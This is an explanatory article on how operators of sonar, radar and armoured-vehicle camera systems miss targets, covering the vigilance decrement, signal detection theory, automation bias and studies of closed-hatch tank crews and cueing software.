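# How remote sensor feeds and recommender systems make operators miss things

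## How attention fades and how displays hide information

Sonar operators, tank gunners, drone crews and security guards spend much of their working time watching a remote sensor feed (the output of a camera, thermal imager, radar or sonar) instead of the scene itself. Many also use a recommender, which is software that selects, ranks or proposes targets, alerts or courses of action. People in these jobs miss things in two ways. They detect less as a watch goes on, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. They also have out-of-view blind spots, where they overlook information because the system does not cover it, display it, mark it or rank it highly.

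A tank gunner's attention can fade while the display also hides information. Under closed hatches, the gunner sees the street through a viewfinder that shows one section at a time. When software detects an armed man, an icon appears beside a small overhead diagram of the tank, and a belt vibrates against the gunner's waist on the side where the man stands. Unarmed civilians trigger no cues, so the gunner has to find them unaided while also driving a robot and answering questions from the crew. Chen (2009) simulated this arrangement in *Effectiveness of Concurrent Performance of Military and Robotics Tasks*. Gunners with the cues found more of the armed men but fewer of the civilians than gunners without them, although every cue was correct.

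### Awareness and its limits

The term "vigilance decrement" covers only decline over time. The longer someone watches for rare events, the fewer they detect or the more slowly they respond. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, date its laboratory study to 1948, when Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for occasional double steps. A gunner in the first minute of a watch has no vigilance decrement, but may already have lost track of who is in the street. Researchers use a wider term, situational awareness, to describe that kind of loss.

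The psychologist Mica Endsley defines situation awareness as having three levels, which Endsley and Jones (1997) applied to combat for the US Air Force in *Situation Awareness Information Dominance & Information Warfare*. Level 1 is perceiving the relevant things around you, level 2 is understanding what they mean for your goals, and level 3 is anticipating what they will do next. A gunner who notices shopkeepers pulling down their shutters has level 1. Realising that the shopkeepers expect shooting is level 2, and working out which alley the shooting will come from is level 3. A miss at level 1 also undermines levels 2 and 3, because nobody can interpret something they never noticed. Endsley and Jones point out that a novice may perceive as much as a veteran and still fail to work out what it all means.

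People have a fixed supply of attention, so giving more to one item can mean giving less to another. A display can therefore hide something without covering it, as when an icon on the left draws a gunner's eyes away from the right. Endsley reviewed US accident reports on commercial airliners and found that poor awareness caused by attention problems in taking in data accounted for 31% of the accidents involving pilot error.

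### Three ways to miss an event

Suppose a lookout with a radio and no weapon steps out of a doorway, and the gunner never reports him. This could happen for three quite different reasons.

- The sensor did not cover the doorway. It lay behind the turret, or a wall blocked the view.
- The lookout was on the feed, but the software left him unmarked because it marks only armed men, and the gunner was following the marks. For an analyst who works from a ranked list, the equivalent is an item so far down that nobody scrolls to it.
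- The lookout stood in the middle of the screen, but the gunner's attention had lapsed. The watch may have gone on too long, or the gunner may have been thinking about the robot. Failing to notice something plainly visible because attention is on something else has its own name, inattentional blindness.

It matters which of these happened, because a remedy for one does not fix the others. An extra camera would have helped with the blocked doorway but might have made the other two problems worse by giving the gunner one more thing to watch. A rest break can restore lapsed attention, but it would not have cleared the view of the doorway.

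Some simple bookkeeping ties the explanations together:

chance of detection = chance that the sensor covers the event × chance that the operator looks at it × chance that the operator recognises it

The three chances can be multiplied because each is conditional on the one before it (the second is the chance of a look given that the event is on the feed). Suppose, for illustration, that the cameras cover 70% of the events that matter, and the gunner looks at 60% of what the cameras cover and recognises 90% of what he or she looks at. The chance of detection is then 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.38. Although each rate seems respectable, the gunner misses 62 of every 100 events: 30 that no camera covered, 28 that were on the feed but got no look, and 4 that got a look but weren't recognised. Training the gunner to perfect recognition would raise the chance of detection only to 0.42.

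A cue is a mark, arrow, sound or vibration that directs the operator to something the system has detected. It might raise the gunner's chance of looking at a marked event from 0.6 to 0.9, and the chance of detecting it from 0.38 to 0.57. But more looks at marked events leave fewer for unmarked ones. If the chance of a look at an unmarked event drops to 0.4, the chance of detecting it falls to 0.25. Where marked and unmarked events are equally common, average detection rises from 0.38 to 0.41, so a test that reported only the average would show a modest gain even though the gunner had lost a third of the unmarked detections. Where unmarked events are three times as common as marked ones, the average falls to 0.33, which is worse than with no cue. The value of a cue therefore depends heavily on what share of the important events the software can mark, as well as on whether its marks are right.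 No cue of this sort can raise detection above 0.7, because software cannot mark what the sensor does not cover.

### Seeing worse and reporting less

The last term, recognition, combines how well an operator can tell a target from a non-target with how sure the operator has to be before reporting one. Signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception, separates the two. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain the distinction in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*.

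Each thing the operator examines makes an impression of some strength that only the operator can observe. Targets make stronger impressions on average, but impressions vary, so the bell curve of strengths for targets overlaps the one for non-targets. The operator answers yes when the impression exceeds a cut-off, called the criterion. A yes to a real target is a hit, and a yes to anything else is a false alarm. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion's position, written c, is its distance from the neutral point halfway between the two centres. A positive c means that the operator leans towards answering no.

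Put the neutral point at zero. The non-target curve then has its centre at −d′/2 and the target curve at +d′/2. With Φ(x) standing for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, the shares of the two curves above the criterion are:

hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Take an operator with d′ = 2 and a neutral criterion, c = 0. The hit rate is Φ(1), or 84%, and the false-alarm rate is Φ(−1), or 16%. If the operator becomes more cautious and c moves to 1, hits fall to Φ(0), or 50%, and false alarms to Φ(−2), or 2%. The operator now misses half of the targets instead of a sixth, without seeing any worse. Two other changes also cut the hit rate:

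| What has changed | d′ | c | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (start of the watch) | 2 | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| The operator demands more certainty | 2 | 1 | 50% | 2% |
| The operator discriminates less well | 1 | 0 | 69% | 31% |
| The operator is not looking 40% of the time | 2 | 0 | 50% | 10% |

A drop in sensitivity and a stricter criterion both lower the hit rate, but the first raises false alarms and the second reduces them. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) therefore argue in *Beyond detection rate* that detection rate alone cannot show what has gone wrong. According to the review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025), studies still rely too heavily on hit rates.

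A strict criterion can be appropriate, as when a gunner's false alarm may mean firing on a civilian. Radiologists at one time learned to use a lenient criterion for a first pass through all the images and a strict one for a second look at the suspicious ones. Restoring a falling hit rate requires knowing whether the criterion or sensitivity has changed. Instructions, rewards and the frequency of targets can all move a criterion, but they won't make a blurred image clearer. Stanislaw and Todorov cite factory inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items as a shift progresses, usually because their criterion has shifted. The remedies that worked for them would have failed if the cause had been a loss of sensitivity.

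Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about whether the vigilance decrement comes from a tighter criterion, as Broadbent and Gregory found, or from lower sensitivity, as Mackworth and Taylor found. In 1979 Raja Parasuraman tried to reconcile these findings by proposing that sensitivity falls only when events come fast and the watcher has to compare each one with a remembered standard. But in 1995 See and colleagues pooled 138 conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell across a wide variety of tasks. More recently, Thomson and colleagues argued that many such falls are artefacts of how sensitivity is calculated. By the formulas above, if d′ stays at 2 while the criterion c rises from 1 to 1.5, hits fall to 31% and false alarms should fall from 2% to 0.6%. In a test with a hundred non-targets, that is the difference between about two false alarms and one or none. A researcher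 who sees no change in false alarms will calculate that d′ has dropped to 1.5, although it is still 2.

Lapses of attention produce a similar illusion. The operator in the last row of the table sees as well as ever and keeps the same criterion, but is not looking 40% of the time. Putting that operator's hit and false-alarm rates into the formulas gives d′ = 1.3 and c = 0.65, which wrongly suggests that the operator has become less sensitive and more cautious. Klein and Feltmate describe a large data set in which this seems to have happened. A first analysis found a loss of sensitivity, but a later one using a different method found lapses instead. They still think it goes too far to dismiss every reported loss of sensitivity, which seems right given how many tasks have shown one. The finding that the criterion tightens is more secure. One fairly innocent explanation is that people begin a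 watch expecting more targets than come, then report less often as they learn the true rate.

### Leaning on automation

When software does part of the detecting, operators can make further kinds of error. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less often than its failures warrant. Automation bias means using the system's output in place of one's own search and judgement. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses "automation bias" for both, but the distinction is useful.

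Either can lead to an omission error, in which someone misses an event because the system did not report it. In the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The driver, who had ignored repeated alerts to keep hands on the wheel, did not step in. In a commission error, someone follows the system's wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the UK Post Office, whose managers found mass embezzlement easier to believe than a software fault, and which wrongly prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters, relying on a faulty accounting system.

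Errors of omission and commission are bad outcomes of two habits that are often sensible. Chen takes the terms for these habits, reliance and compliance, from the researcher Joachim Meyer. Reliance is taking no precaution when the system gives no alert, and compliance is acting when it does. In Meyer's account, different faults weaken each habit. When a system misses targets, people learn not to trust its silence, so reliance falls. When it raises false alarms, people learn to ignore its alerts, so compliance falls. In some later experiments, however, false alarms also reduced reliance, apparently by lowering trust in the system as a whole.

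Designers cannot simply choose a system that avoids both misses and false alerts, because detection software has its own sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c). Suppose a detector with d′ = 2 examines 10,000 objects, of which 100 are armed men. At c = 0 it correctly marks 84 of them but also marks about 1,570 harmless objects, so only one alert in twenty is genuine. At c = 1 the false alerts drop to about 225, but the detector misses half of the armed men. When targets are rare, even a decent detector produces mostly false alerts, so it is understandable when an operator stops responding to them.

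In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that complacency and bias are overlapping effects of where people direct their attention. When a person has several tasks and an automated system has worked well so far, the person shifts attention from checking the system to the tasks that the system doesn't do. The person then checks less often or less completely, or looks at the raw data without taking it in. This does no harm if the automation is right, but if it fails silently the result is an omission error, and if it gives wrong advice the result is a commission error. Parasuraman and Manzey found these effects in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not remove them.

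The overlap is not complete, since someone who reads the contradictory evidence, understands it and sides with the computer anyway has a problem of judgement more than of attention. A missed failure doesn't prove complacency either, because a person who checks as often as the failure rate warrants will still miss some failures. The account best explains why the habit of skipping checks grows. Each skipped check that does no harm makes the next one easier to skip, and only a failure that the operator notices discourages skipping. If a system fails once a year, its operator can skip the check on hundreds of days without harm.

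## Radar and sonar operators on long watches

During the Second World War, British aircraft patrolled the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. On each long flight, an observer watched a radar screen for the small blip that meant a submarine. The observers had trained hard and were motivated, but they missed more and more blips as a watch went on, and the submarines they missed went on to attack Allied shipping. In 1943 the Royal Air Force brought in the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why and to work out how long a radar shift should last.

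Mackworth replaced the radar with a simpler display, which Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A six-inch pointer moved around a plain white face by the same distance every second. Occasionally it made a double jump, which the person watching had to report. This happened 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred movements. Some people watched for two hours without a pause, some for one hour, and some for two half-hours separated by a half-hour break.

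In the two-hour sessions, accuracy fell by about 10 percent after half an hour, according to the National Academies chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection*. It then fell more slowly for the remaining hour and a half. People who took the break recovered completely. In many later experiments, accuracy stopped falling within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of the loss came in the first 15.

Mackworth also tried two ways of rousing people in the middle of a two-hour watch. One group watched the clock while waiting for instructions by telephone. Waiting made them worse overall, but after an hour, a single message urging them to try harder sharply increased their detections. Another group had a second board showing an aircraft that would supposedly enter a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth told them to be on high alert and expect more signals then, but this made no difference. Klein and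 Feltmate conclude that interrupting people helps but exhorting them doesn't. Both results fit that conclusion, although the telephone message interrupted people and exhorted them at the same time.

### Why watchers fade

An obvious explanation for missed signals is that watching a pointer is boring. According to the underload account, a dull task lowers the watcher's arousal. Robertson and colleagues proposed a variant in 1997, in which repetition makes people "mindless", so that they respond by routine and put less effort into the task. If this explanation is right, people should find watching undemanding, and a richer task should hold their attention better.

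Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews take nearly the opposite view. They think watching for rare events is hard work and uses up mental resources faster than the watcher can replace them. If so, people should report a heavy workload, and their performance should decline faster when a display demands more of them.

Thomson, Besner and Smilek argue that the amount of attention people have stays constant over a watch, but they lose control over where it goes. Minds wander by default, and preventing this takes control. As control weakens, more attention goes to daydreams. If they are right, anything that jolts the watcher back to the task should help at once, even if it provides no rest.

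Some experiments with more demanding displays support depletion, while others support underload. When harmless events come faster, people detect fewer signals and their detection declines more steeply, even if the proportion of signals stays the same. Irregular timing also worsens performance, apparently because it removes the brief rests people take between predictable events. Both results fit depletion, as does a 1963 experiment in which Jerison had people watch three displays at once and found that detection declined from the first signal. But Adams and colleagues had people watch between 6 and 36 sources for several hours and found little or no decline, which fits underload better. The participants still missed many signals throughout, so a busier screen is a doubtful remedy. Loeb and colleagues later found that extra mental demand helps only up to a fairly low level, after which the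 decline returns.

In *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness* (2003), Grier, Warm and colleagues tested Robertson's idea more directly. They had 64 students act as inspectors in an imaginary electronics factory for 50 minutes. Every three seconds a part appeared for a fifth of a second, drawn as a large dot with a smaller dot on each side. One part in twenty was faulty, with one of the small dots too far out. Half of the students pressed a key for each faulty part. The others pressed it for each good part and did nothing for a faulty one, a procedure that Robertson's group had designed to lull people into a routine.

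Detection fell in both groups, but less among the students with the supposedly mindless task. Both groups rated their workload towards the upper end of the scale, far higher than people who had sorted playing cards rated theirs. They were also more worried and distressed than the card sorters.

This makes it hard to argue that watching is effortless, but it is weaker evidence that the watchers ran out of effort. Each student in the workload comparison rated the task only once, at the end, and someone who had spent 50 minutes fighting off daydreams might also call it exhausting. Both groups of watchers scored lower than the card sorters on engagement (energy, motivation and concentration), which is roughly what the underload account predicts. The comparison of detection rates also has a problem, because a student who was supposed to press for good parts but drifted off and stopped pressing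 would have been credited with detecting every faulty part that went by.

Quick recoveries are the best evidence for a failure of control. A telephone call cannot restore depleted mental resources, but detections rose sharply when the call came in Mackworth's experiment. Klein and Feltmate describe another experiment, in which people watched a clock for double steps and pressed a button whenever a light flashed. Over the session they detected fewer double steps and responded more slowly to the light. Interruptions of 30 seconds every five minutes greatly reduced both effects. Depletion could still explain these results if 30 seconds provides some rest, or if the telephone call persuaded people to draw on reserves. Jumping spiders show a decline much like the human one, and caffeine reduces it, so part of the explanation may have little to do with daydreaming.

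Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single theory will cover all of these findings, and the evidence supports them, because the effect of faster events looks like depletion and the effect of the telephone call looks like a recovery of control. The theories have also been flexible. In *Predicting Human Performance III*, Teichner (1972) observed that psychologists had applied most of the major theories of the previous 25 years to the decline, and that all of them could account for it. Teichner took this as a sign of how little anyone understood the decline.

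### Do watchers see less or report less?

Another possibility is that only people's criterion for reporting a signal tightens, as they learn how rare signals are. One analysis of 30 published studies, which Klein and Feltmate cite, supports this. At first, people made more reports than there were signals, and over the session the number of reports fell towards the number of signals.

Parasuraman tested the proposal about fast events and remembered standards on listeners. In one task, people heard bursts of noise and had to detect a faint tone hidden in a few of them. In the other, they heard a series of tones and had to notice when one was slightly louder than the rest, which meant remembering the normal loudness. The sounds came 15 or 30 times a minute. Hits and false alarms declined in both tasks at both rates, as they would if people were adopting a stricter criterion for reporting a signal.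 Sensitivity fell only in the loudness task at the faster rate.

To test their claim that scarce false alarms create spurious losses of sensitivity, Thomson and colleagues had people watch a stream of words and respond to any four-legged animal. For one group, they mixed in lures, creatures without four legs, which drew enough false alarms to make a decline in them visible. Sensitivity seemed to fall when the researchers calculated it over all the words, but when they used only the animals and lures, it did not change and only the criterion moved. Newer studies that separate out lapses of attention have also confirmed the stricter criterion more consistently than the loss of sensitivity, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*.

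A good deal of the decline in detections over a long watch is probably a change of criterion, meaning that operators become less willing to report doubtful signals. This is an objection to the theory that their eyesight or hearing fails, but it doesn't make a convoy any safer. A submarine gets through just as easily whether the operator misses the blip or sees it and doesn't report it.

Learning the true signal rate also cannot fully explain the decline. Mackworth's watchers recovered fully after a half-hour break, and people do not forget in half an hour that signals are rare. People warned about the danger zone were told to expect more signals, which should have relaxed their criterion, but the warning had no effect. If the decline comes from a change in criterion, something besides expectation must be causing that change, perhaps motivation or fatigue.

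### Laboratory clocks and real watches

The size of the decline in real operations is much less certain. The wartime reports of the problem came from real patrols, not from Mackworth's laboratory, but they were suspicions more than measurements. Teichner tried to plot the results of 37 laboratory studies on common graphs and complained that the decline was "more presumed than established". For stationary signals, such as a spot of light, the decline was small and essentially over after about 35 minutes. Teichner attributed the larger decline for moving signals to eye strain. Mackworth's pointer was a moving signal, so eye strain may partly explain his result, the most famous in the field.

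Most of the people in these studies were also beginners who took part in one or two sessions after a little practice, but training can remove the decline for at least some tasks. Fisk and Schneider trained people for several hundred trials, until detecting the target had become automatic, and the trainees' performance then stayed stable throughout the session. This kind of training probably works best for targets that do not change position or meaning.

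In a typical laboratory study, 2% to 5% of events are signals, but real watches often have far fewer. Since people detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rarer, a laboratory test may overstate an operator's overall detection rate even if it exaggerates the decline over time.

The type of display also matters. In 1971, the psychologist Donald Broadbent reviewed the evidence and concluded that detection does not decline when signals stay in view. An observer who looks away from a radar screen may permanently miss a brief blip, but an analyst can scroll back through a recorded sonar image.

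### Searching the seabed after a night awake

Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, studied people who search sonar images of the seabed for threats. Navies collect these images with unmanned vehicles, and operators may go through a whole data set without finding a threat. They often start the search tired because they have already been out on the water running the vehicles.

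The researchers recruited 41 active-duty military personnel with formal training in the task and had them stay awake for about 24 hours without naps, caffeine or nicotine. They excluded five people who might have slept and analysed the other 36. Each operator did four searches, starting at 7 a.m., 6 p.m., 12:30 a.m. and 7 a.m. the next day. The images came from real practice missions, with artificial targets added. Each set contained ten targets, including five of the main type the operator had orders to find. Operators worked at their own pace for up to three hours, drew a box around anything suspicious, named its type and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

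In three of the four searches, software drew a dashed circle around anything it classed as the main type of target, and the operator accepted or rejected each circle. The software missed some targets and circled some harmless objects. Its error rates, which the researchers kept secret, resembled those of systems in service. Every operator did one search without circles, either on the first morning or that evening, while still alert.

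| | Alert, no cues | Alert, with cues | After midnight, with cues | Next morning, with cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main targets found | 78.7% | 79.4% | 80.5% | 78.3% |
| False-alarm rate | 80.2% | 82.1% | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| Average search time (minutes) | 89 | 103 | 84 | 73 |
| How well confidence tracked accuracy | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Trust in the cues (1 to 7) | n/a | 3.40 | 3.20 | 2.91 |

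Alert operators found about four targets in five with or without the cues. The false-alarm rates look very high because Smith and colleagues defined them unusually. They divided false alarms by the sum of false alarms and correct rejections, but counted a correct rejection only when an operator correctly labelled another type of target or rejected a wrong circle, not when the operator rightly ignored empty seabed.

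Tiredness did not reduce the number of targets found either. By the last search, the operators' average alertness, estimated from wristband data, had fallen from above 80 out of 100 to 58, below the threshold of 70 for serious fatigue. They still found 78% of the main targets and finished half an hour sooner than they had with the cues on the first day.

No operator searched without cues while tired, so the study could not test whether the software kept their performance up. In an earlier study by the same group, operators who stayed awake for about as long kept up their performance without any cues. Smith and colleagues therefore think expertise and practice are more likely explanations than the software. Operators were always most tired on their fourth search, so improvement with practice could have hidden some harm from fatigue.

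Judgement held up less well than detection. The fourth row of the table shows how well an operator's confidence separated correct calls from false alarms, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. This score fell from 0.75 to 0.70 because operators' average confidence in false alarms rose from 2.1 to 2.5, while their confidence in correct detections stayed at about 3.6. The change is modest, but the navy uses these ratings to decide what to send to inspect or neutralise an object, so misplaced confidence can waste a mission.

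Trust in the software also fell, although its accuracy had not changed. This had little effect on how operators responded to the circles. Throughout the study, they rejected about a fifth of the correct ones and accepted about a quarter of the wrong ones. The cues evidently did not prevent the loss of trust or the misplaced confidence. It is unknown whether they made the misplaced confidence better or worse, again because operators did not search without cues late at night.

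The study's results for trained operators are encouraging, but they provide little evidence about the vigilance decrement because the study compared one session with another, not the start of a session with its end. Operators could also keep each image on the screen for as long as they liked, a condition under which Broadbent expected no decline.

### Breaks, feedback and inserted signals

Mackworth's half-hour break is still the clearest remedy. It restored performance completely, but alternating half an hour on watch with half an hour off takes two operators per screen. The 30-second interruptions would take much less staff time, but they only reduced the decline, and somebody would still have to cover the screen during them if a signal might appear and vanish.

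Klein and Feltmate report that Mackworth could also reduce or eliminate the decline by telling people how they were doing. Such feedback is difficult to give on a real watch, because nobody knows at the time which blips the observer has missed.

Supervisors can avoid that problem by adding test signals to the feed, since the operator can then get immediate feedback on each one caught or missed. Test signals may help even without feedback, by making signals less rare. In 1969 Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six discs every two seconds and asked them to report when one disc was slightly larger. They varied the share of rows with a larger disc from 2% to 36%, and people detected a higher proportion of the larger discs when these were more common. In clock tests from the same era, added signals helped only if they resembled the real ones.

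In Baddeley and Colquhoun's study, however, false alarms rose along with hits. If inserted signals relax the criterion from 1 to 0 for the operator in the earlier example, whose sensitivity is 2, hits rise from 50% to 84%. But in a watch with a thousand harmless contacts, false reports also rise, from about 20 to about 160. That may be a good trade if a second operator can check each report in seconds, but a terrible one if each report sends out an aircraft. Using the extra signals in training instead may be safer. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several studies in which people who had trained with frequent signals did better later, even when signals were rare.

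Sonar operators who listen for their targets have further options, since people generally keep watch better by ear than by eye, and better still when the same signal reaches both at once. When Corcoran and colleagues made a series of sound pulses abruptly louder halfway through a watch, listeners detected more of the signals for the rest of the session.

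## Tank crews who see through cameras

Unlike sonar operators, who never see the seabed directly, tank commanders lose a direct view when they rely on a screen. With the hatch open, the commander stands head and shoulders above the turret and looks around with the naked eye or binoculars. Minkov, Brickner and colleagues (2013), in *Future Combat Vehicle (FCV)*, tested a closed-hatch vehicle for the Israeli army but still rated the open hatch best for sharpness and breadth of view. The open hatch also keeps directions simple, because the commander's line of sight matches that of the gun and the main sights. The commander can also hear shots and engines, as far as the crew's headphones allow. The National Academies' *Recommendations for Research* advises against cutting tank crews off completely from battlefield noise, which can contain information.

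A tank commander who stands with their upper body outside the tank can be shot. GCN (2008) reported that this exposure was the tank's weak spot, but that standing there was still the best way to find out what was going on.

Tank crews used to look out through periscopes when the hatches were closed. In newer designs, they watch screens fed by cameras mounted on the outside of the tank. This lets the crew sit deep in the hull and designers leave the turret unmanned, which makes it smaller and lighter.

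### What a camera view loses

A vehicle's own bodywork can hide the ground next to it from its cameras. In the first Israeli trial, this made it hard for crews to judge the distance of nearby threats, and they hit obstacles, especially in towns. More cameras can close such gaps, but a crew still cannot watch every direction at once. In *Human Dimension Challenges to the Maintenance of Local Area Awareness* (Metcalfe, Cosenzo and colleagues, 2010), people patrolled a simulated town with a 360-degree display and reported possible threats. They were most likely to miss threats that were far away, behind the vehicle or in view only briefly. The display covered the area behind the vehicle, so people probably missed those threats because they didn't look there in time. They may have looked at the distant ones without recognising them.

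Some arithmetic shows why distance is such a problem. In June 2026 the US Marine Corps asked manufacturers for a system that merges the pictures from 4 to 10 cameras into one 360-degree view, at a resolution such as 1080p or 4K (Peck, 2026, *Marine Corps looks to equip armored vehicles with 360-degree cameras*). Normal eyesight can separate details about a sixtieth of a degree apart, so a picture as sharp as direct vision needs roughly 60 pixels per degree. Suppose the cameras share the circle equally without overlapping, and a man 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide stands 500 metres away.

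| System | Pixels per degree | Size of the man in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Four 1080p cameras (1,920 pixels wide) | 21 | 1 wide, 4 high |
| Ten 4K cameras (3,840 pixels wide) | 107 | 6 wide, 21 high |
| Full circle squeezed into one 4K picture | 11 | half a pixel wide, 2 high |

Good cameras could show more detail than the eye can see, but merging their pictures into one panorama can lose that detail. The Marines also want a zoom, which restores the detail but narrows the view.

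Showing a wide view on a narrower screen also affects driving. For the US Army Research Laboratory study *Indirect Vision Driving With Fixed Flat Panel Displays*, Smyth, Gombash and Burcham (2001) had eight military drivers take a Humvee around a marked course. They drove both with direct vision and with roof cameras that fed a row of screens in the cab. The screens spanned 110 degrees, while the cameras took in 150, 205 or 257 degrees, so objects appeared at about 73%, 54% or 43% of their natural width.

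The drivers were 26.5% faster with direct vision than with the screens, and hit slightly fewer lane markers. On the screens, they drove more slowly as the camera view widened, although the compressed image made them feel they were going faster. They preferred the least compressed view for steering and the wider ones for choosing a route. They also reported a heavier workload with the screens, and most felt some motion sickness. The course was almost flat, with clear markings and good visibility, so the disadvantage of the screens could well be larger on rough ground.

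In *Image Parameters for Driving With Indirect Viewing Systems*, van Erp and Padmos (2003) found that drivers need to see objects at natural size more than they need a wide view. In simulators and real vehicles, halving the magnification made steering less stable and led drivers to overestimate speed and distance. Widening the view from 50 to 100 degrees improved steering, but not enough to make up for halving the magnification. A driver is therefore worse off when the same screen shows twice as wide a view at half the size, though a commander watching for an ambush may want the wider view.

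Cameras also make depth harder to judge. A single camera sends the same picture to both eyes, so drivers lose the stereoscopic vision they use to avoid nearby obstacles. They can still get some idea of longer distances from movement and the shape of the terrain. David Randall, an official at the US Army's night-vision directorate, told GCN that soldiers driving by a night-vision sensor on the front of a vehicle sometimes ended up in a ditch. In the Israeli simulator, crews misjudged slopes and rolled their vehicles.

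Finally, a crew in the hull has to keep track of several directions at once. Suppose the hull faces north, the gun points east and the commander has switched the screen to the rear view, which faces south. A man standing to the east appears on the left of the screen, but he is to the driver's right and straight ahead of the gun. A commander standing in the turret can look along the gun, but one in the hull has to work out the directions or rely on symbols. The Israeli designers let the view turn only in steps of 90 degrees, which crews readily accepted. Maps raise a similar problem. The National Academies panel wanted tank maps to offer two settings, one with north at the top for talking to other tanks and one with the direction of travel at the top for navigating and locating targets.

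### The Israeli two-person tank

Minkov and colleagues combined most of these problems in one experiment. They built a simulator of a new tank in which a commander and a second soldier sat side by side in the hull, and compared it with a simulator of an existing four-person tank. Each person in the new tank had five screens covering 150 degrees. Their views overlapped in front, so together they could see 210 degrees at a time. Software marked possible targets on the screens, and the crew had to identify them.

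Four crews of experienced tank operators took part in two experiments, two crews in each. After two days of training, each crew spent two and a half days carrying out missions in both vehicles across towns, countryside and open ground. They had to find a safe route, hit targets and avoid threats.

In the first experiment each vehicle operated alone, and the crews did about equally well in both vehicles. The Israeli army withheld the figures for security reasons. With only two crews, a fairly large difference could have gone undetected. The result is therefore better evidence that two people can do the job than that they do it as well as four. An experienced officer who watched the trials saw crews in both vehicles struggle when they had to deal with more than two events at once, and colleagues had to repeat messages to them. Some crews also had objects on their map that they could not find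 in the outside view.

The researchers then added an overhead picture of the vehicle and the ground around it, along with a tilt gauge that warned of rollovers. Collisions and rollovers stopped. The simulator had the position of every object and could generate the overhead picture from that data, whereas a real tank would have to assemble one from its sensors. The simulated target detection was also more reliable than some of the technology then available.

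In the second experiment, commanders also led a second tank. They destroyed an average of 43% of the targets from the four-person tank and 27% from the two-person tank. Whenever they were busy with one tank, they neglected the other. The difference in targets destroyed does not measure the effect of replacing direct vision with screens, because the four-person crew also had two more people to share the work. Minkov and colleagues attributed the difference largely to overload, and suggested either more automation or a third crew member for command vehicles.

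*Stryker ICV-D*, a report by the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), describes a field test of an eight-wheeled troop carrier with a 30 mm gun in an unmanned turret. In Germany in April 2018, platoons with the new vehicle accomplished their task in 14 of 16 missions against an opposing force. Their leaders unanimously preferred it to the older version for fighting a comparably equipped enemy, because crews could detect and defeat targets at longer range. Yet the crews felt that their situational awareness was worse in it, and the testers' first recommendation was to restore "true 360-degree" awareness.

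These findings are compatible because a powerful sight helps a crew see whatever it points at, but the crew may still lose track of everything else. The complaint was based on perception, though, not on a count of missed threats. But in another test in September 2018, DOT&E found that a different set of Stryker upgrades improved the crew's awareness compared with the previous model.

### Warnings by sound and on a map

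Sound can reach a crew member who is looking the wrong way. Pei, Zhao and colleagues tested this with 30 men in an armoured vehicle simulator (*Factors Affecting the Situational Awareness of Armored Vehicle Occupants*, 2024). When an enemy vehicle appeared, the men got a sound, a mark on a small map in the corner of the screen, or both. The researchers also paused the simulation at random and asked the men questions about the scene.

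| | Map only | Sound only | Map and sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 85.5% | 89.7% | 96% |
| Correct operation of the weapon | 94% | 92.7% | 98.8% |
| Score on awareness questions | 73.3 | 81.7 | 75 |
| Seconds to destroy the target | 19 | 58 | 23 |
| Share of gaze on the map area | 12.8% | 1.1% | 4.7% |

The men shot most accurately with both the map and sound, and they spent less time looking at the map than when it was their only warning. Pei and colleagues concluded that using two channels raises situational awareness, but the men scored better on the study's awareness questions with sound alone. This may be because men without a map had to search the scene themselves and so learned more about it. Those men also took about three times as long to destroy the target, which would give it more time to shoot back.

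The evidence is weaker than a sample of 30 suggests. For some of the study's other comparisons, the published p-values are what t-tests on six scores would give. The paper also contradicts itself on automation, which its abstract associates with lower awareness and its conclusion with higher awareness. Combining map and sound is promising for accurate shooting, but the study does not establish which warning leaves a crew best informed.

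### Long quiet periods and sudden action

All of these simulations kept their crews fairly busy, but real crews may wait inside a closed vehicle for hours or even days and then have to fight within seconds. The US Army asked the National Research Council to study such jumps in workload, with special attention to tank crews. The council's panel found many anecdotes and case histories of performance getting seriously or dangerously worse after a jump, but little research on the jump itself. It therefore based most of its advice on separate research into watchkeeping, sleep, stress and switching between tasks.

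A crew member who has watched an empty screen for an hour may already be worse at detecting targets when the first one appears, an effect called the vigilance decrement. Heavy headphones and helmets add discomfort and fatigue, and lack of sleep makes the decrement worse. In one study the panel cited, a single well-timed two-hour nap reduced dips in alertness during 54 hours of sleep deprivation. But the panel concluded that naps, stimulants and other countermeasures help mainly on the first night of continuous operations and cannot overcome the impairment on the second or third.

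Once the shooting starts, the commander has to combine information from the screens, the intercom and two radio channels, and can easily confuse who is speaking. People under a heavy workload do not always do the most important task first. They may also stay on one source of information too long, which is called attentional tunnelling. A commander who has been expecting an attack from the north may take ambiguous signs as confirmation and neglect the south. Screens could make this mistake harder to correct, because the commander will not see anything unexpected in the southern view without choosing to call it up.

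The panel suggested that crews use the quiet period to finish routine jobs early, rehearse what they will do and make contingency plans, while their superiors enforce a sleep schedule with staggered naps. It also suggested making hot spots and weapon flashes brighter and keeping them on the screen longer, which would suit the brief threats that people missed in the 360-degree study. The panel was more wary of automation, which often replaces one kind of work with another and leaves operators less able to notice errors or take over.

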